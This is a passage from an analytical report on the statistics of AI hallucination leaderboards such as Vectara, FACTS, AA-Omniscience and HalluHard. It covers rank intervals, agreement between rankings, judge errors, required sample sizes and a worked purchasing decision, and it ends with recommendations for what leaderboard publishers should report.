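Apart from SHROOM-Visions, these studies tested their methods on general benchmarks or simulated data, and none ranked language models by hallucination rate. The counting rule works for hallucination rates too, but the paired version needs item-level results, which Vectara does not publish. Anyone working from the table therefore has to assume that the models' failures are unrelated, which makes the intervals too wide if the models tend to fail on the same articles.

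The table below compares eight models from Vectara's August 2025 edition as a small leaderboard, on the assumption that each summarised all 1,000 articles. Eight models form 56 comparisons when each direction counts separately. Dividing a 5% error rate equally among these comparisons means that a gap must exceed 3.12 standard errors to be statistically significant.

| Model | Failures | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Rank interval |
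|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 0 | 2 | 1 to 6 |
| o3-mini-high | 8 | 0 | 2 | 1 to 6 |
| Mockingbird-2-Echo | 9 | 0 | 2 | 1 to 6 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 14 | 0 | 1 | 1 to 7 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 1 | 1 to 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 to 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29 | 3 | 0 | 4 to 8 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 49 | 5 | 0 | 6 to 8 |

Six of the eight models could be first. They include gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three times as many failures as Gemini 2.0 Flash but is 3.08 standard errors behind it, just short of the threshold for ruling it out. A comparison using the paired verdicts might well separate these two models.

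For the first 15 models in the full August table, the paired verdicts would make no difference. Their rates ran from 0.6% to 1.5%, or 6 to 15 failures if they summarised practically every article. In the overlap most favourable to the leader, the model with 15 failures also failed on all six articles that the leader failed on. The two models would then disagree on nine articles, all in the leader's favour. Equally good models would produce this result with probability 1/512, or 0.2%. But 15 models form 210 comparisons, which lowers the corrected threshold to 0.024%, so even this result would not separate the two models. Within this group, every model's rank interval is therefore 1 to 15.

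The new test with 7,731 articles separates some of the best models. In the March 2026 table, one model had a hallucination rate of 1.8%, GPT-5.4 nano had 3.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had 3.3%. If these three were the whole leaderboard, the first would have rank 1, and the other two would each have an interval from 2 to 3. The first model's lead over GPT-5.4 nano is 5.2 standard errors, which would be significant even after correcting for every pairwise comparison among 100 models, where the threshold is 4.4 standard errors.

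With this stricter correction, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could not be distinguished from any model with a rate between 2.1% and 4.7%. A reader with the full table can find the model's rank interval by counting the models below 2.1% and above 4.7%. If the models with the closest rates shared half of its failures, the upper limit would fall to about 4.3%.

### Why some rankings survive random errors

How far apart the models are largely explains why random errors reorder some leaderboards and not others. If S is the standard deviation of the models' true rates and σ is the standard error of each measured rate, the expected correlation between the results of two independent tests is roughly

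S² / ( S² + σ² )

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 models on harmful requests and cultural taboos in ten countries. The share of harmful requests that succeeded was 43.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 59.2% for GPT-5 mini. With 4,500 requests per model, the standard error is about 0.7 points. If S is 6 points, the expected correlation is 0.99. The judge disagreed with human annotators on about one in six of a sample of these responses. Flipping that many labels at random would shrink the gaps between models by about a third, and most gaps would still be much larger than the standard error. Errors that affect one model more than another could distort the ranking more.

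Rates in Vectara's August 2025 table ranged from 0.6% to more than 18%. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 4 points and the typical standard error was 0.6 points, the expected correlation for the whole table was about 0.98. But the top 15 models were within 0.9 points of each other, with standard errors of about 0.3 points. If their true rates had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the expected correlation among them was only about 0.3. The test could therefore reliably separate good models from poor ones and still rank the leading models in a largely random order.

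## The same models on different leaderboards

With enough articles, Vectara could rank its leading models in a stable order. That order would still differ from the one on AA-Omniscience, because Vectara checks summaries against an article, while AA-Omniscience measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. Comparing the same models on several leaderboards helps to separate disagreements caused by such differences from those caused by chance. Two other leaderboards, FACTS and HalluHard, also cover enough of the same models to be useful here.

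### FACTS and HalluHard

Google DeepMind (2025) launched FACTS together with Kaggle, a data-science site that Google owns. Kaggle runs the tests and keeps some of the questions private. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe four parts, all scored by accuracy, so higher is better:

| Part | Task | Questions | Judge | Typical 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Write a long answer using only a supplied document | about 1,700 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | ±2.3 |
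| Multimodal | Answer a question about an image | 1,522 | an automatic judge with a human-written list of facts | ±3.5 |
| Parametric | Answer a short factual question from memory | 2,104 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | ±2.0 |
| Search | Answer a hard question with a web search tool | 1,884 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | ±1.9 |

The margins of error do not account for the judges' mistakes, which are large for Grounding. People labelled 320 answers to test the two judges. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5 caught 46 of the 68 ungrounded answers but also wrongly failed 69 of the 252 grounded ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 and wrongly failed 42. If those error rates held on the leaderboard, a model that never hallucinated would score about 78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro led Grounding with 74.2%.

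Google also competes on FACTS, and its Gemini models took the first two places in the December 2025 results. Cheng and colleagues used judges from two companies for Grounding because language models tend to favour their own output. For Parametric, they found that a panel including o3 and Grok 4 gave the same ranking as Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

The choice of questions could help or hurt Google's models. Parametric includes only questions for which Gemini 2.5 Pro, using search, had found an answer supported by Wikipedia. Search excludes every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, Grok 4 was more accurate from memory than Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Parametric, Gemini 2.5 Pro is ahead of Grok 4 by 4.6 points. The different topics may explain the reversal, but so could an advantage from Google's question selection.

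*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests whether sources support what a model says. It has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and coding, and continues each conversation for three turns. The model has to cite a source for its factual claims. A judge then looks for the source and reads it, and the claim fails if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In coding, where citations are rare, a whole response fails if it relies on a package or function that doesn't exist.

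### Few models match

A fair comparison needs the same version of a model with the same reasoning setting. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 46.4% with reasoning off and 25.7% at high effort, so a different reasoning setting alone could create a gap of about 20 points.

This rules out two obvious candidates, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 appears on all four leaderboards, but Artificial Analysis tested it with high reasoning, HalluHard lists it with reasoning on and off, and FACTS and Vectara do not name a setting. FACTS tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its thinking mode, while HalluHard used the default. The current leaders on AA-Omniscience, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, cannot be used either because they came out long after the FACTS and HalluHard results.

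In the publishers' launch results, two models match on three leaderboards:

| Model | Vectara, hallucination rate (Nov 2025) | AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate (Nov 2025) | FACTS, average accuracy (Dec 2025) | HalluHard, hallucination rate (Feb 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | not in launch edition | 68.8% | 61.9% |
| Grok 4 | above 10% | 64% | 53.6% | not tested |

The percentages in a row are not comparable because they measure different things. The table also can't show whether the leaderboards agree. Only Vectara and FACTS include both models, and Vectara's article doesn't give Grok 4's exact rate, so the models' order on Vectara is unknown.

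### Measuring agreement between rankings

FACTS is a better test because its four parts are separate leaderboards for the same 15 models. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It counts the pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

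Three models are enough to show the calculation:

| Model | Parametric | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 74.2% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 62.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro beats the other two models on both parts, so two of the three pairs keep the same order. The third pair, o3 and Opus 4.5, changes order. Tau is therefore (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Even a tau of 1 would be weak evidence that the rankings are related, because three models can be ranked in only six ways and two unrelated rankings would match perfectly one time in six.

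The full set of 15 models forms 105 pairs, and the values of tau are:

| | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Multimodal | | 0.43 | −0.09 |
| Parametric | | | 0.14 |

With 15 models, the tau between two unrelated rankings falls between −0.38 and 0.38 about 95% of the time. The two highest values are just outside that range, but neither is significant after correcting for six comparisons. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of −0.2 to 0.5 for Grounding and Parametric. None of the six intervals extends above 0.7, so the data rule out close agreement, but they don't show whether most of the parts are related at all. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the 15 models come from only four companies and models from the same company often behave alike.

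Cheng and colleagues give Claude Sonnet 4.5's Search accuracy as 74.5% in their main table and 69.8% in a more detailed one. These calculations use the higher figure. Using the lower one would change tau by at most 0.02.

### Is a reversal larger than chance?

A low tau could come from random errors that shuffle nearly equal models. To check a pair of models, a reader can compare the gap between them on each leaderboard with the margin of error for that gap. If a leaderboard prints a margin for each model, the margin for the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, as with standard errors of independent rates.

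o3 leads Opus 4.5 by 26.5 points on Parametric, with a margin of error of 2.9, but trails it by 25.9 points on Grounding, with a margin of error of 4.0. Both gaps are far too large for chance to explain the reversal.

Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 also change order between the two parts. Grok 4 leads by 25.4 points on Parametric and trails by 0.1 points on Grounding. The Grounding difference is within the 3.3-point margin of error, so the scores don't establish a real reversal.

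Parametric and Grounding rank 43 of the 105 model pairs in opposite orders. In 31 of these, the gap between the two models exceeds its margin on both parts. Even one such pair would rarely arise by chance, because random error would have to produce a significant gap in the wrong direction.

More questions would not make the two rankings agree. Ten times as many would shrink the margins of error to about a third of their current size, but o3 and Opus 4.5 would still be in opposite orders on the two leaderboards. A few of the 12 uncertain reversals might disappear, while others would become statistically significant.

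### Three causes of reversals

The first cause is that recalling facts and keeping to a text are different skills. On Parametric, o3 benefits from facts it learned in training. On Grounding, an answer fails if even one claim goes beyond the document, so using those facts can make an answer fail. Grounding also fails answers that are too vague to be useful, so unsupported claims may not be the only reason for o3's low score there.

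Abstention is another cause, and the Parametric results make it possible to isolate its effect. Cheng and colleagues report how often each model declined to answer, which is enough to apply Artificial Analysis' formula (wrong answers divided by all answers that were not correct) to the same data. The last column counts answers on which the judge was undecided as wrong:

| Model | Correct | Declined | Hallucination rate by AA-Omniscience's formula |
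|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 94% |
| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 7.9% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.2% | 29.9% | 55% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 20% |

The most accurate of these models has the worst hallucination rate, and the least accurate has the best. Across all 15 models, tau between the accuracy and hallucination-rate rankings is −0.45. Both rankings use the same answers and the same judge's verdicts, so the difference must come from the formula. On AA-Omniscience itself, Opus 4.1 also had a lower hallucination rate than Grok 4 at launch (48% against 64%), though Artificial Analysis may have run Opus 4.1 in a different reasoning mode.

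The third cause is whether the model has to supply its own sources. DeepSeek-V3.2 was close behind the leader on Vectara's new test, which had a rate of 3.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% left it outside the top 25. On HalluHard, Gemini 3 Pro did better, with a rate of 61.9% against 75.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning and 76.8% with it. (The versions may differ slightly, because Vectara published its results before DeepSeek's final release of V3.2.)

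Coding, which Vectara doesn't test, accounts for about nine of the 14 points between Gemini and DeepSeek without reasoning. In the other three fields, the average gap is 6.5 points. Fan and colleagues checked up to 15 claims from each of 100 conversations per field, and claims from the same conversation are likely to fail together. Even if all 15 always passed or failed together, the margin of error would be about 6.3 points, slightly less than the 6.5-point gap.

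Vectara's prompt contains the article, so a cautious model can repeat what is there. On HalluHard, the model has to remember both a source and its contents. Web search helps more with identifying the source than with reporting its contents accurately. On research questions, it cut GPT-5.2's rate of bad references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the share of claims without support in the cited source fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%.

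### Averaging the leaderboards

Publishers often deal with conflicting rankings by averaging them. The FACTS score, for example, is the plain average of its four parts. Independent errors partly cancel in an average, so combining the four printed margins gives Gemini 3 Pro's average a margin of about ±1.2 points, narrower than on any single part. An average also makes it harder for a developer to reach the top by tuning a model for one task.

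But the average depends on the weights, and no set of weights suits everyone. The table shows the three leading models under four choices:

| Grounding / Multimodal / Parametric / Search | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | **68.8** | 62.1 | 61.8 |
| 10 / 10 / 10 / 70 | **77.8** | 63.2 | 71.3 |
| 70 / 10 / 10 / 10 | 68.9 | **69.3** | 66.5 |
| 50 / 50 / 0 / 0 | 57.6 | **60.6** | 56.9 |

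Gemini 3 Pro leads with equal weights because of its large advantage in Parametric and Search. Gemini 2.5 Pro takes the lead when Grounding counts for more than about 67% of the score and the other three parts share the rest equally. Its lead in the third row is 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error. The weights in the last row might suit a product that reads documents and images without search. The lead there is 3.0 points, with a margin of error of about 2.9.

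Equal weights also don't give the parts equal influence. Parametric scores have a standard deviation of 19 points across the 15 models, compared with 7 for Search, so Parametric affects the order much more. Rescaling each part to the same spread would move GPT-5 past Gemini 2.5 Pro into second place and Claude Opus 4.5 from sixth to fourth.

Adding AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate to such an average would create a further problem, because abstaining on a question always improves that rate but never improves FACTS accuracy. The combined score would therefore depend on an unstated decision about how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

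### Choosing the closest test

A buyer with one main use can instead rely on the leaderboard closest to that use. According to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks benchmark results, GPT-5.2 led FACTS Grounding in March 2026 with 76.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro led Multimodal with 46.9%. For a tool that answers questions from company documents, the Grounding result is more relevant than the Multimodal result or the average of all four FACTS parts.

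With this choice, the buyer loses the smaller margin of error of an average and is exposed to the faults of one judge. The buyer also needs to check how each test scores unhelpful answers. Vectara's leaderboard and FACTS Grounding both test fidelity to a supplied text, but a vague summary can pass on Vectara's and fails on FACTS Grounding. A hospital that needs complete summaries of discharge letters should therefore give more weight to FACTS Grounding, despite its weak judges, or check completeness separately.

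The buyer should choose the test before looking at the rankings. The December results have four parts and two different leaders, so someone who already prefers Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro can find a test that supports that choice. When a product has several uses, the buyer can set weights in advance according to how often each use occurs and how much harm an error would do. If the leader changes under other reasonable weights, the composite doesn't show which model is better for that product.

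## What publishers should report and decision-makers should demand

After choosing the most relevant leaderboard, a buyer still has to decide whether a model's lead on it is real. Publishers rarely report enough information to tell, although they already have most of what is missing: the model settings, the counts and every verdict. Collecting the rest would require some human labelling and a few hundred extra outputs per model.

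### Existing guidance

The fullest official advice is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the European Union. The network completed the guide in July, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network advises testers to use power analysis (a calculation of how many items a test needs to detect a given gap), run each item several times, check automatic judges against human verdicts, record versions and settings, and report standard errors or intervals.

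The guide builds on AI 800-2, a draft from the US standards agency NIST. NIST announced the draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, where it asked for comments from procurement specialists and business decision-makers as well as testers.

The network wrote its guide for organisations that run existing tests. The guide doesn't cover how to interpret results or how to test propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A hallucination rate depends partly on what a model knows and partly on its propensity to answer when unsure, so the guide only partly applies to hallucination leaderboards.

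*Measuring what Matters* (2025) is mainly about whether a benchmark measures the intended ability, but its recommendations include preparing for leaked test items and using statistical methods to compare models. According to DIGIT, the research team also made a checklist for researchers, developers and regulators to use before they rely on a benchmark.

### Ten things to publish

1. The exact model version, provider, test date and settings. Changing only the reasoning setting moved GPT-5.2's rate by about 20 points on HalluHard's legal questions. The International Network warns that two providers can also serve the same model with materially different capabilities. The publisher's software needs these details to run the test, so it can export them with the results.

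2. The number of items and each model's denominator. Two models that face the same questions on AA-Omniscience can have very different denominators. Printing the number of failures beside the percentage costs nothing, and it would also have shown whether GPT-5.4 nano's lead on Vectara's leaderboard was 9 articles or 22.

3. The answer rate, with technical failures counted apart from abstentions. Artificial Analysis retries a failed request up to 30 times, reviews the questions that still fail, and withholds results if persistent failures have affected them. A publisher without time for this can at least count empty replies separately.

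4. A 95% interval that allows for related items, with a statement of what it describes. NIST found that the usual formula gives needlessly wide intervals for performance on the fixed items, but valid ones for performance on similar new items. The cheapest correction for grouping is the clustered standard error, which only requires the publisher to record which items share a source. NIST also tried a more elaborate model that estimates question difficulty and model ability together. It gave narrower intervals for 22 models, at the price of more assumptions.

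5. Paired counts. For every pair of models, the publisher should state how many items only the first failed and how many only the second failed. For 50 models this makes a table of 2,450 numbers, which a short script can calculate from the stored verdicts. Item-level results are better still where the items are public, because readers can then resample them.

6. The judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model family, from a human-labelled sample. The AI Security Institute notes evidence that language-model judges grade models from their own family more highly and can prefer longer outputs. Errors of this kind change ranks as well as rates.

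7. Results over several wordings of the prompt. Dividing the existing items among ten wordings needs no extra outputs.

8. Repeated runs on at least part of the test. Running 500 of Vectara's 7,731 articles twice would add 6.5% to the number of outputs and show how often a model's result changes. An average cannot show this. In NIST's data, models scored about 83% on both a set of questions about tables and a set of logic questions, but they were more consistent from run to run on the table questions.

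9. Rank intervals in place of single ranks. The publisher can calculate them from the verdicts it already has, with a method that allows for ties.

10. A log of changes to the data, prompt and judge, with old and new scores side by side. The cheapest way is to run a new judge on the stored outputs, and to test a handful of models on both the old and the new items.

The log is needed because a change to the scoring software can reorder a leaderboard even when the models and questions stay the same. TAIRC's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions to its Open LLM Leaderboard in February 2025 because the software had rejected some correct mathematical answers over their formatting. Some models moved more than 200 places as a result.

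The log should also list every version of a model that the publisher tested, including those it never displayed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that one provider had tried 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers, before releasing one. If 27 equally good variants were run on Vectara's test and their chance errors were independent, the lowest measured hallucination rate would be about 0.4 points below the true rate by luck alone, which is twice the gap between GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

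### A cheaper way to check the judge

Human labelling is the most expensive item on the list, but publishers can avoid much of it by choosing which outputs to label. In the earlier example, the judge has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and the model's true hallucination rate is 4%. The judge flags 5.1% of the outputs, and three in eight of those flags are false alarms.

If people label 200 randomly chosen outputs, they will find about four false alarms, and the estimated share of all outputs that are false alarms will have a standard error of about 1 point. If they label 200 flagged outputs instead, they will find about 75 false alarms, and the standard error will fall to 0.18 points. Random sampling would need about 6,100 labels to reach the same standard error.

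Missed hallucinations are harder to find, because only about one in 120 of the outputs that the judge passed contains one. If the judge gives a score, as Vectara's does, people could label more of the outputs that only just passed and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. The estimate of sensitivity would still be rough, but sensitivity matters less than specificity when hallucination rates are low.

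Anthropic advises testers to report how well the judge agrees with human experts and to consider using a judge that isn't one of the models under test. Having more people read each output costs more, but Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* found that one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. That advice is meant to capture differences of opinion, such as whether a comment is toxic. Whether an article supports a sentence is usually less a matter of opinion, so two readers who discuss their disagreements seem a reasonable minimum.

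Using one sample per model family is a compromise. Fiedler's results favour a separate sample for each model, but a publisher could draw separate samples for only the few models near the top of the ranking.

### How three leaderboards score

The table applies the list to Vectara's leaderboard, AA-Omniscience and the December 2025 launch of FACTS. "Established" means the International Network's guide contains the advice, "extended" means the list adds a requirement to that advice, and "new" means the guide has no equivalent.

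| Item | Status | Vectara | AA-Omniscience | FACTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | established | partly | yes | partly |
| Item count and denominator | extended | yes | partly | yes |
| Answer rate | extended | yes | partly | partly |
| Intervals that allow for grouping | established, except for grouping | no | no | partly |
| Item-level results or paired counts | extended | no | no | no |
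| Judge's error rates by model family | extended | partly | no | partly |
| Several prompts | new | no | no | no |
| Repeated runs | established | no | no | no |
| Rank intervals | new | no | no | no |
| Log of changes with both scores | extended | partly | partly | launch edition |

Several of the "partly" entries are close calls. Vectara publishes its judge's accuracy, but on other datasets and without a breakdown by model. Readers can use AA-Omniscience's three scores to calculate the share of wrong answers, but not to separate abstentions from partially correct answers. FACTS reports margins of error, but they are about the size given by the formula for independent questions, so they probably don't account for grouping.

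The new items have precedents in research, including PromptEval and several methods for rank intervals. TAIRC suggests that performance tiers are often more informative than a strict order. None of the three leaderboards provides paired counts, though they are among the easiest items on the list to report. The network asks testers to keep full logs but not to publish them.

### How many items a comparison needs

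Before running a test, a publisher or buyer can calculate how many items it needs to detect a given gap:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / gap²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance threshold. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. In an unpaired comparison, V is p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two hallucination rates. In a paired comparison, V is d − gap², where d is the share of items on which the two models get different verdicts.

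For rates of 4% and 5%, the unpaired calculation gives about 6,700 items per model. If the models' verdicts differ on 5% of items, the paired calculation gives about 3,900. The table repeats this for other gaps, assuming each time that the worse model also fails on half of the items that the better one fails:

| True rates | Different verdicts | Items, unpaired | Items, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
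| 4% and 6% | 6% | 1,900 | 1,200 |
| 4% and 5% | 5% | 6,700 | 3,900 |
| 4% and 4.5% | 4.5% | 25,500 | 14,100 |
| 3.1% and 3.3% | 3.3% | 122,000 | 65,000 |

Vectara's 7,731 articles are therefore enough to detect a one-point gap at these rates, but not a half-point gap. The required sample sizes also assume that items are independent and that the judge makes no errors. If items are grouped, the required size is multiplied by the design effect. With a judge that has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, an unpaired comparison of 4% and 5% hallucination rates requires about 13,400 items instead of 6,700.

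### A purchasing decision

Statistical significance doesn't measure whether a gap matters to the buyer. A gap of 0.2 percentage points means 2,000 more hallucinated outputs per million, which could matter a great deal to a hospital group, but Vectara's test is too small to detect it. For a firm that produces 5,000 summaries a year, the same gap means ten more errors a year, which would hardly matter even if a much larger test had detected it.

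Suppose a hospital group is choosing between GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to summarise a million discharge letters a year. If Vectara's rates carried over to these letters, GPT-5.4 nano would produce 2,000 fewer hallucinated summaries. The 95% interval for the gap runs from −0.35 to 0.75 percentage points, which corresponds to anything from 3,500 more to 7,500 fewer.

Suppose also that GPT-5.4 nano would cost the group $30,000 a year more, and that staff spend an average of $10 finding and correcting each hallucination. (Both figures are invented.) The extra cost pays for itself only above a certain gap:

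break-even gap = extra cost per year / ( outputs per year × cost of one hallucination )

Here it is 30,000 / (1,000,000 × 10), or 0.3 points. The measured gap is smaller, and the interval extends well to either side of it. The group should treat the two models as tied on accuracy and take the cheaper one. Running its own test would not easily settle the question, because confirming a gap of 0.2 points would take about 65,000 letters.

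For the model with a hallucination rate of 1.8%, by contrast, the interval for its lead over GPT-5.4 nano is 0.8 to 1.8 points, or 8,000 to 18,000 fewer summaries with hallucinations a year. At $10 each, avoiding even 8,000 would justify paying $80,000 more a year, if the lead also holds for discharge letters.

The $10 average should be treated with caution, because Vectara's test counts a wrong date and a wrong dose alike. If one hallucination in a hundred led to harm costing $5,000, the average would rise to $60, and the break-even gap between GPT-5.4 nano and Flash-Lite would fall to 0.05 points. No practical test could detect a gap that small. The hospital would do better to use the money to have staff check the doses in every summary, whichever model it buys.

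### When to treat models as tied

The same reasoning gives a rule for any pair of models. The buyer works out the break-even gap first, then compares it with the 95% interval for the more expensive model's lead:

- If the whole interval is above the break-even gap, buy the more expensive model.
- If the whole interval is below it, buy the cheaper one.
- If the interval includes it, treat the models as tied and choose on cost, speed or data protection, unless a wrong choice could cost more than a local test.

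When the models cost the same, the break-even gap is zero, and a tie means that the difference is not significant. The buyer can then choose the model with the lower measured hallucination rate if there is no other reason to prefer one. With more than two candidates, the intervals have to account for the extra comparisons, as they do in Multiple Comparisons with the Best.

The rule applies only if the leaderboard's task resembles the buyer's. If it doesn't, or if an error could seriously harm someone, the buyer should run a local test even when the leaderboard shows a clear winner. NIST is also preparing guidance on local testing. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), a draft published in August sets out four stages for an organisation to build its own evaluation.

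For the hospital group, about 1,400 letters would be enough to detect a gap as large as that between 1.8% and 3.1%, if the worse model also failed on half of the letters that the better one failed on. At those rates, a judge would flag about 70 of the 2,800 summaries from the two models, few enough for clinicians to read them all. Clinicians should also read a sample of the summaries that passed, because a judge that misses many hallucinations would shrink the measured gap, and the group would then need more letters.

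The group should write down the break-even gap and how it will analyze the results before it sees any of them. It should also tune its prompts on a separate set of letters. The International Network counts tuning on the items used for the final result among the most common and consequential mistakes. With only a few hundred letters, the usual error bars would be too narrow, as Bowyer and colleagues found, and the test could detect only large differences.

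### Publishers' objections

Repeated runs cost money, especially for a leaderboard with dozens of models, but a publisher doesn't have to repeat everything. Artificial Analysis already bases the number of runs on the size of the test to some extent. It runs a set of 100 document tasks five times and the 3,000 questions of AA-Omniscience once.

Software can also determine when to stop testing. *Knowing When to Stop* describes a method that repeats only the items whose results remain uncertain. In a test of 200 items with ten planned runs each, it eliminated 57% to 97% of the planned trials. The AI Security Institute's *Optimal stopping* introduces an open-source tool based on this principle.

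Testing fewer items saves computing, but this is less useful when models rank close together. Arviv (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, reports cutting computing by 80% on a leaderboard of models that read images, with intervals up to 2.5 points wide. At a hallucination rate near 3%, an interval that wide would take about 760 articles. An unpaired comparison on so few articles would not distinguish even a 1.8% rate from a 3.1% rate.

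Leakage is a more serious concern, because developers could train their models on any items that became public. Paired counts avoid this problem, since they contain no text and no verdicts on single items. Releasing verdicts under anonymous item numbers carries a small risk, because a developer whose servers processed the test prompts could try to match its records to the verdicts and learn what the judge penalises. A publisher worried about this can release only the paired counts, but must then calculate the clustered intervals and rank intervals itself, because readers can't calculate them from the counts alone.

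Private methods, code and data also make an evaluation harder for others to scrutinise, as Ghosh (2026) points out in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*. Independent testing is one way to address this. NIST has begun a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, though it will start with models that interpret images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. A similar body could audit a hallucination leaderboard's verdicts without releasing the leaderboard's articles.

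Publishers also say, with some justification, that readers want one number. Grouping models into tiers is one compromise, but it forces a publisher to draw lines that the data don't support. In the eight-model table from Vectara's August 2025 results, gpt-oss-120b did not differ significantly from either Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-5 with minimal effort, but those two differed significantly from each other. Putting them in different tiers would separate gpt-oss-120b from at least one of them. Rank intervals avoid this problem and take up little more space than single ranks. The table can still list models in order of hallucination rate, with "1–6" beside Gemini 2.0 Flash instead of a single number.
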